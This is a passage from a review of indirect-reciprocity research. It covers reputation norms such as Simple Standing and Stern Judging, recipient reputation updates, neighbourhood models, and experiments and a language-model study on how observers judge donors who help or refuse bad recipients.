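Reputations with more than two levels let observers avoid acting on a single mistake. Laura Schmid and colleagues studied such reputations in 2023, and Kawakatsu and colleagues list these "nuanced quantitative assessments" among the mechanisms that could maintain cooperation when opinions are private.

In a crude version, observers judge each act by L3 but refuse a person only if his last two acts both earned bad labels. With 1 percent assessment errors, the chance that Dev wrongly refuses Ben falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000, so cooperation rises. A wrongful refusal also does Dev less harm, because nearly everyone gives him a bad label for it, but only the roughly 2 percent who also mislabel his act just before or just after it will refuse him. ALLC therefore gains so little by never wrongly refusing anyone that, without action errors, it can invade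 only if b/c exceeds about 50 instead of 2.

But this tolerance allows a mutant that refuses every second recipient to invade. Each refusal earns it one bad mark, and the help that follows usually prevents another. The mutant saves half the cost of helping and loses only about 1 percent of the help it would receive, so it invades whenever b/c is below about 50. Wide resistance to ALLC and ALLD therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to mutants that defect part of the time. A more elaborate scoring system might detect this mutant, but if opinions are independent, Murase and Hilbe's result rules out strict stability for any number of levels.

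### Judging the recipient as well

Observers can also learn from how other people treat someone. In *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, Murase and Hilbe (2023) allowed an act to change the recipient's reputation, and *The Other Side of the Coin* (2024) also studied norms for recipients. Tham and colleagues later applied the idea to private assessment and found that all 61 of the highly cooperative and stable norms in their search update the recipient's reputation.

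One rule that worked especially well in their model was *recipient image scoring*, under which observers label a recipient good if he receives help and bad if he doesn't. Tham explains in Kobe University's press release that someone who sees Bob help Charlie may infer that Bob, at least, considers Charlie worthy of help. Observers who disagreed about Charlie now agree about him without having to talk.

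A short calculation shows how much this helps when everyone sees every act. Suppose people follow L6, there are no action errors, and observers mislabel a small fraction e of donors and of recipients. Let v be the share of observers who privately think badly of a person who is otherwise in good standing. When such a person helps another, the observers who doubt the recipient condemn the donor and a further e mislabel him, so the donor's share of doubters becomes v + e. Without recipient updates, doubt increases with every act. With them, a person who receives help starts again with only e. People are donors and recipients equally often, so

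v = ½(v + e) + ½e,

which gives v = 2e.

A donor who is among the doubters refuses the recipient. Nearly everyone then thinks badly of the donor for refusing, and of the recipient for having been refused. Let u be the share of people in this position. A recipient who already has such a reputation gets refused again and keeps it, so

u = ½v + ½(v + u),

which gives u = 4e. Cooperation under L6 is therefore about 1 − 6e, or 94 percent with 1 percent errors, compared with 50 percent without recipient updates.

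L6 also still resists ALLC. Unconditional cooperators lose their good reputation each time they help someone whom everyone else refuses to help, so their goodness is only about 1 − 8e. They give more help and receive less than L6 players at every b/c. ALLD can invade only if b/c is below about 1 + 8e. L6 fails completely under ordinary private assessment, but now it combines high cooperation with resistance to both mutants.

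Under L3 the benefit is smaller. The same method gives a cooperation level of 1 − 3e, slightly lower than the usual 1 − 2e, because each mistaken refusal damages two reputations instead of one. The upper limit on b/c rises from 2 to 3.

If Tham and colleagues use evolutionary stability in the usual sense, ALLC cannot invade any of their 61 norms either. Recipient updates would then be the simplest known way for a population with private opinions to have both high cooperation and robustness to ALLC. Tham and colleagues do not think recipient updates make gossip or public institutions obsolete, and suggest that several such mechanisms evolved together.

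The calculation also shows that a mistake can harm someone who did nothing wrong. If Dev refuses Ben because of a mistake, everyone now thinks badly of Ben, and others refuse him too until he has a chance to help someone. Tham warns that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion or bullying, if people treat someone badly because they see others doing so. Whether people actually judge recipients this way is still an empirical question.

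### Combining reputation with personal experience

People know some of those they meet from personal experience and others only by reputation. In *A model of local and global reciprocity*, Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026) assume that public reputations already exist and ask whether personal experience can make up for the weakness of image scoring, a very simple norm under which conditional cooperators normally lose to ALLC.

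The population consists of small neighbourhoods of n people. A person plays with a neighbour with probability λ, and otherwise with a stranger. In the basic strategy, people help a neighbour if the neighbour's most recent act within the neighbourhood was to help, and help a stranger if the stranger has a good reputation. The rule for neighbours extends *tit-for-tat*, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. Intended help sometimes fails, but nobody helps by accident.

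ALLC does worse than its neighbour in local games because the neighbour refuses once after ALLC accidentally fails to help, while ALLC goes on helping. In games with strangers, ALLC gains from a better reputation, so local games have to be common enough to keep ALLC out. Games with strangers also have to be common enough to keep ALLD out, because a defector and its neighbour both end up with nothing in local games and only reputation can make their payoffs differ.

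With two people in each neighbourhood, b = 3, c = 1 and 10 percent errors of both kinds, the equations give a range of λ from about 0.42 to 0.54 in which neither can invade. Such a range exists only if

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2e)(1 − *a*)],

where *a* is the rate at which intended help fails. With the same two kinds of error, L3 and L6 also have this lower limit under public assessment. The range becomes smaller as neighbourhoods grow, and can disappear.

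But the basic strategy produces very little cooperation. One accidental refusal between neighbours starts an endless series of refusals that damages both people's public reputations. At λ = 0.5, people help only about 7 percent of the time.

Kawakatsu and colleagues then let people also consider a neighbour's public reputation. In the most forgiving version, people refuse a neighbour only if that neighbour refused someone locally last time and has a bad reputation. With error rates of 1.25 percent and λ = 0.6, this rule raises cooperation from under 1 percent to about 95 percent, and the neighbourhood still resists both ALLC and ALLD. Forgiving a local refusal usually raises cooperation more than forgiving a bad reputation.

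Unlike people who are generous at random, people who use this strategy still refuse anyone with two marks against them, so defectors seldom benefit. The exception is a neighbourhood of two with frequent errors, such as a rate of 20 percent, where a defector often gets a good reputation by accident and its forgiving neighbour helps it. The most cooperative strategy is then open to invasion, so cooperation and stability conflict again. This conflict disappears in a neighbourhood of three, because the defector's two neighbours keep helping each other.

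These results depend on an unusual test of invasion. Kawakatsu and colleagues assume that people imitate only their neighbours, so they compare a mutant's payoff with its neighbours' payoffs, not with the average elsewhere. In the forgiving example with λ = 0.6, an ALLC player earns about 1.93, its neighbour 1.94 and everyone else 1.90. ALLC therefore declines within its own neighbourhood, but it would spread if people could imitate anyone.

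## How do people actually judge someone who helps a bad recipient?

The models show what follows from each pivotal judgment, but they don't show which one people make. If people approve of a good donor who helps a bad recipient, that would point to a Type 1 norm, while disapproval would point to Type 2 or Type 3. Distinguishing Type 2 from Type 3 requires varying both the donor's and the recipient's reputations, which most experiments don't do. Experiments should also test whether people still consider a good donor good after the donor refuses to help a bad recipient, as all of the leading eight norms prescribe.

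### An experiment that varies both reputations

Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, asked people in Japan to imagine working in a restaurant where one colleague (the recipient) asks another (the donor) to take over a night shift, and the donor agrees or refuses. The text described each colleague as well liked or disliked, or gave no description. Combined with the donor's two choices, this made 18 scenarios. A separate check showed that participants rated recipients without a description as neutral.

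The researchers collected 1,850 responses through a crowdsourcing site. Each participant saw one scenario, and each scenario received about 100 ratings. Participants rated how reliable, likeable and approachable the donor was on five-point scales, and the researchers combined the three answers into a score from 0 to 1. They then classified the 18 score distributions as good (mostly high), bad (mostly low) or neutral (peaked in the middle).

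The table leaves out neutral recipients, because the results for them were the same as for good recipients.

| What the donor did | Good donor | Neutral donor | Bad donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Neutral |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Neutral |
| Refused a good recipient | Neutral | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Good | Neutral | Bad |

Participants rated a good donor who helped a bad recipient, the pivotal act Norm(C,B,G), as good. They rated a bad donor who helped a bad recipient, Norm(C,B,B), as neutral, and a good donor who refused to help a bad recipient, Norm(D,B,G), as good. The first two rows are identical, so the recipient's reputation did not change the category of a donor who helped. The donor's own reputation did change it, by the same amount whether the recipient was good or bad.

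Other research on moral judgment also suggests that a bad past reduces the credit people get for a good act. Protzko and Schooler (2023) found this in nine studies in *Moral contamination*, and the more immoral the person had been, the less credit they got. Bad acts, however, looked equally bad whoever committed them. In the restaurant scenarios, by contrast, a good donor who refused a good recipient was rated higher than a neutral donor who did the same. This may be because participants there rated the donor as a person, so a donor described as well liked had an advantage before doing anything. In *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences*, people also judged bad agents slightly more harshly than good ones for identical choices.

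The scenarios also stated that everyone in the restaurant, including the participant, had the same opinion of each colleague. A donor who helped a disliked colleague therefore knew that the colleague was disliked. Under private assessment, the donor may think better of the recipient than the observer does, which gives the observer an extra reason to excuse the help. If people approve without this excuse, they would probably approve with it too.

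### Gradual reputations

In the table, a single act never turns a good donor bad or a bad donor good. Yamamoto and colleagues built a norm on this pattern, called *gradating*. Reputations are bad, neutral or good. Helping anyone raises the donor's reputation by one level, up to good. Refusing a neutral or good recipient lowers it by one level, down to bad. Refusing a bad recipient leaves it unchanged.

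The model used to test the norm has shared reputations, and intended help sometimes fails but nobody misjudges an act. Everyone assigns reputations in the same way, and players differ only in which of the three kinds of recipient they help. This gives eight action rules, including unconditional cooperation (ALLC) and unconditional defection (ALLD).

Without errors, the only evolutionarily stable rule is to help neutral recipients and refuse everyone else. If everyone follows it, reputations rise and fall equally often, the population is split evenly among the three reputations, and people help only a third of the time.

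The results are better when some attempts to help fail and a few players with random rules keep entering the population. With b = 3, c = 1, and failure and random entry both at 2 percent, a population that began with equal shares of all eight rules went through four stages. Defectors spread first, followed by players who helped only neutral recipients. Players who helped only good recipients then replaced them, and players who helped both good and neutral recipients eventually became the majority. Cooperation rose to nearly 100 percent. With 5 percent failures and 1 percent random entry, however, the population stayed at the second stage and cooperated about a third of the time.

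The tolerant rule that won in the first case refuses very few people. A good person becomes bad only after failing twice without a success in between, so with 2 percent failures only about 1 person in 2,500 is bad at any time. Without errors, ALLC earns the same as tolerant players and can enter by chance, although Yamamoto and colleagues expect defectors to remove it again. With 2 percent failures, the model's equations imply that a rare ALLC player earns less than tolerant players unless b/c is above about 1,200. This resistance to ALLC depends on everyone sharing the same reputations, as it does for the leading eight.

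The gradual norm has the same weakness as the rule of refusing only people whose last two acts earned bad labels, because a player can refuse half the time and still receive help. With 2 percent failures, a player who refuses when his reputation is good and helps when it is not earns more than tolerant players if b/c is below about 50, and the simulations set it at 3. Testing the eight action rules cannot reveal this weakness, because they ignore the player's own reputation.

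### Earlier scenarios and the question of groups

The 2025 experiment extended three smaller ones reported in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020). Each had 200 participants, who rated donors in all four combinations of act and recipient. The first used the night shift scenario, the second a neighbour asking for personal advice, and the third an anonymous giving game in which the recipient had previously given either five times out of five or never. The donor had no stated reputation. Scores ran from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9, and the table shows the medians.

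| What the donor did | Night shift | Advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |

People rated helping a bad recipient almost as highly as helping a good one. In all three experiments, at least three quarters of participants gave the helper of a bad recipient a score of 9 or more, so only a minority clearly disapproved.

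The median score for refusing to help a bad recipient was exactly at the midpoint. The scores had a single peak in the middle, so most participants held back from judging rather than splitting into one group that approved and another that condemned.

Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, repeated the giving-game scenario with 604 Japanese participants, who rated donors on a scale from 0 to 100. They first divided participants into two groups by which of two painters they preferred, then varied whether the donor and recipient belonged to the participant's group. Participants rated donors about 4 points lower for helping a bad recipient than for helping a good one, and about 16 points lower for refusing a good recipient than for refusing a bad one.

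The difference in ratings between donors who helped a good recipient and donors who helped a bad one was about 6 points larger when the donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group than when both belonged to the other group. For donors who refused to help, group membership did not clearly change the effect of the recipient's reputation. People may therefore judge helping a bad recipient slightly more strictly within their own group, but a few points on a 100-point scale is too small a difference to count as condemnation.

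When Tateishi and Imada asked participants whether they would themselves give money to the donor, participants were more willing if the donor had dealt with a good recipient, even if the donor had refused to help that recipient. This result is hard to explain and contradicts the participants' own reputation ratings. Tateishi and Imada suggest that Japanese participants may dislike extreme generosity. Another possibility is that some participants answered as if the question were about the recipient, which would produce the same preference whether the donor had given or refused.

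Mashima and Takahashi found a more mixed result in an earlier scenario study of 282 people, which Tateishi and Imada summarise. Participants considered helping a bad recipient more generous than helping a good one, but less socially appropriate, and they were less willing to cooperate with a donor who had helped a bad recipient. The answer may therefore depend on whether researchers ask how kind the donor is or how well the donor upholds social order. Participants in the Yamamoto experiments answered questions mainly about likeability and reliability, which probably favours people who help.

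### What people do when help costs money

People lose no money by saying that a donor is likeable, so experiments with real payments are a useful check. In *Reputation-based cooperation*, Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016) had 160 people in the Netherlands play 100 rounds of a helping game in groups of ten. Before deciding whether to help, donors saw the recipient's last three decisions. In two of the game's three versions, they could also look up how helpful the other person in one of those decisions had been.

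Refusals made up 62.5 percent of donors' information requests when the information was free and 87.5 percent when it cost money. Donors were much more likely to help someone who had refused an unhelpful person than someone who had refused a helpful one. They were also less likely to help someone who had helped an unhelpful person, but this effect was only about a third as strong. When the researchers analysed each participant separately, only one clearly distinguished between people who had helped helpful recipients and people who had helped unhelpful ones.

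Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, found no such effect. Their 152 participants helped people who had helped others, regardless of who had received the help. They considered the earlier recipient's reputation mainly when the person had refused to help. When they first learned that the earlier recipient was bad, whether the person had then helped or refused made no significant difference to their decision. This last result came from only 254 decisions, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

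Observers who really do ignore how people treat bad recipients are following L7 (Staying), another Type 1 norm.

Older games gave conflicting results. According to Tateishi and Imada, Milinski and colleagues found in 2001 that participants did not consider the earlier recipient's reputation, while Bolton and colleagues found in 2005 that people who had helped good recipients received more help than people who had helped bad ones. The second result is the best evidence for a strict pivotal judgment in actual behaviour. But neither study showed whether participants judged good and bad donors differently, so their results don't distinguish Type 2 from Type 3.

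Swakman and colleagues also found a few "cautious defectors", who helped 60 percent of the time when they had not helped recently but only 15 percent of the time after helping twice. They resemble the player who exploits gradual reputations by refusing to help whenever his own reputation is good.

### How language models judge the same acts

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on 43,200 prompts because people increasingly ask such models for advice about others. The models dated from 2023 to early 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and several versions of Llama. Each prompt described a donor who helped or refused to help a recipient with a good or bad reputation, and asked for a verdict of good or bad. The prompts varied the names and the kind of help, but not the donor's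 earlier reputation.

All the models except Llama 2 7B rated helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad. Their ratings varied much more for bad recipients. Most rated helping them as good but differed on refusals, so their average judgments fall between image scoring and Simple Standing (L3). Newer and larger versions were usually closer to Simple Standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to Stern Judging (L6), while Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B often rated both helping and refusing a bad recipient as bad.

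This resembles the human results. People accept help for bad recipients and are undecided about refusals. Most of the models, which had to choose between two labels, approved of helping and varied in their judgments of refusals.

Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 people who all adopted one model's judgments and could help everyone, no one, or only those with a good reputation. With shared reputations and b/c = 5, people cooperated about 96 percent of the time under Stern Judging, 75 percent under Simple Standing and 51 percent under image scoring. With private reputations, cooperation fell almost to zero under Llama 3.3 70B's norm, and only norms close to image scoring sustained moderate cooperation. Asking four of the models to maximise cooperation moved their judgments towards image scoring, which was a poor choice when reputations were shared. The simulations assume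 that everyone follows the same model's advice completely, so they are better evidence about the norms than about how language models would be likely to affect society.

### From ratings to a yes-or-no rule

The human evidence fits Type 1 best. Most participants rated helping a bad recipient as good, and the studies that found some disapproval mostly found little. It is harder to tell which Type 1 norm people follow, because the leading eight norms have no neutral label.

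Neutral ratings in the 2025 experiment are better classified as good or bad by the direction of change in the donor's reputation. A good donor who becomes neutral has lost standing and is labelled bad, while a bad donor who becomes neutral has gained standing and is labelled good. If nothing changes, the donor keeps the old label. Giving every neutral rating the same label does not work, because a good donor would stay good whatever he did if neutral counted as good, and a bad donor could never recover if it counted as bad. Classifying by direction gives exactly the assessment rule of L1 when applied to all eight combinations of good and bad reputations. Yamamoto and colleagues also describe their norm as an extension of L1.

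Converting ratings to "good" or "bad" is fairly safe for the pivotal judgment, that of helping a bad recipient, because almost any cut-off would label it good. In the 2020 medians, if helping a good recipient counts as full approval and refusing one as full disapproval, helping a bad recipient is one seventh of the way towards disapproval in two experiments and level with full approval in the third.

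Another option is to keep the intermediate values. Le and Baek do this in their versions of the leading eight, as do Lee and colleagues in their continuous model. A simpler approach is to treat the rating as a probability. Suppose each observer condemns the pivotal act with probability k, observers mislabel a small fraction e of acts, and there are no action errors. The share of observers who doubt an otherwise well-regarded helper is then

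v = e + kv, so v = e/(1 − k).

Repeating the earlier Type 1 calculation with this value gives a cooperation level of 1 − 2e/(1 − k), and ALLC can invade when b/c exceeds 2/(1 − k). If k is one seventh and e is 1 percent, cooperation is 97.7 percent instead of 98 percent, and the b/c threshold for invasion is 2.3 instead of 2. Mild disapproval would therefore leave a population close to the Type 1 result. A fixed minority who always condemned the act would be more disruptive, because their disapproval would accumulate.

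The conversion is less reliable for refusals. Rounding a median at the midpoint to good gives Simple Standing, while rounding it to bad gives image scoring. If a neutral rating means that observers don't change the donor's reputation, a good donor stays good, as all of the leading eight require. If it means that each observer is equally likely to approve or condemn, Glynatsi and colleagues calculate that ALLC can invade above b/c = 2 even when everyone shares the same opinions. The first reading has better support, because participants in 2025 still rated good donors as good after they refused a bad recipient.
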